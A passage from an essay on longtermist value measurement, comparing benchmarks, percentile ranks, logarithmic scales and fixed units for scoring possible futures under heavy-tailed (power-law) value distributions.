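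Using the average of the best 0.01% of futures as the benchmark, instead of the 99.99th percentile, takes account of how good those futures are. If value follows a power law with an index of 2, the benchmark rises from 100 to 200 and the expected score falls from 2% to 1%. With an index of 1.1, the expected score falls from 0.25% to 0.02%. It can never exceed 100% with this benchmark, because the average of the best futures can't be lower than the average of all futures. But the benchmark is infinite if the index is 1 or less.

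Percentile rank has the opposite weakness. Under the power law with an index of 2, a guaranteed future at the 60th percentile has a higher average rank than an even chance of one at the 10th or the 99.99th (60 compared with 55), but the guaranteed future is worth about 1.6, while the gamble is worth about 50 on average. We can use ranks to identify an unusually good future without a value function, but maximising the average rank would often lead to poor decisions when value is heavy-tailed.

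A logarithmic scale adds the same amount to a future's score each time its value increases tenfold. If common-sense utopia scores 0, a future ten times as good scores 1, and one 10^22 times as good scores 22. This makes it easy to plot these futures on one chart. But on this scale, a guaranteed future worth ten utopias has a higher average score than a coin toss between a future worth one utopia and a future worth 80, even though the coin toss has about four times the expected value.

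Maximising the average logarithm of this fraction means adopting a different value function, not just a more convenient way of writing the old one. The new function would make any risk of extinction unacceptable, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It also can't score futures worse than extinction, because their values are negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

A fixed unit avoids the mistake with uncertain ceilings, because a unit of value counts equally whether spacecraft are fast or slow. In the earlier example, the two policies are worth about 50 and 100 units. We can also judge how good a particular future is without knowing the ceiling. Forethought lists a similar method as one way to compare moral views, and suggests that one possible unit is the difference in value between the actual world and an otherwise identical one in which somebody stubs their toe.

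The unit must be better than extinction by a known amount. A century of today's world may not qualify if we count animals, since people disagree about whether farmed and wild animals have lives worth living. MacAskill avoids this problem by counting only human lives when he compares the present day with possible futures. We also can't tell from a fixed unit that one future falls far short of another that was within reach unless we score both.

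### Does a tiny score mean a barren future?

The choice of measure can affect people's attitudes even when it doesn't change the ranking of options. Moorhouse's worry about a "missing mood" was that tiny scores make good futures sound barren.

The same future can seem vast or tiny depending on the unit used to measure it. Suppose common-sense utopia lasts for a million years, with a hundred billion people alive at a time. That amounts to 10^17 person-years. A century with today's eight billion people contains 8 × 10^11, so the utopia is equivalent to 125,000 such centuries, even before counting how much happier its people are. But on a linear view, it achieves only about 10^-22 of what humanity could achieve with all the reachable stars in the same period.

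Losing the utopia can matter a lot, even though the second description, heard alone, might make the loss seem minor. This entire century is worth less than 10^-27 on the same scale, and we still think wars and famines are important.
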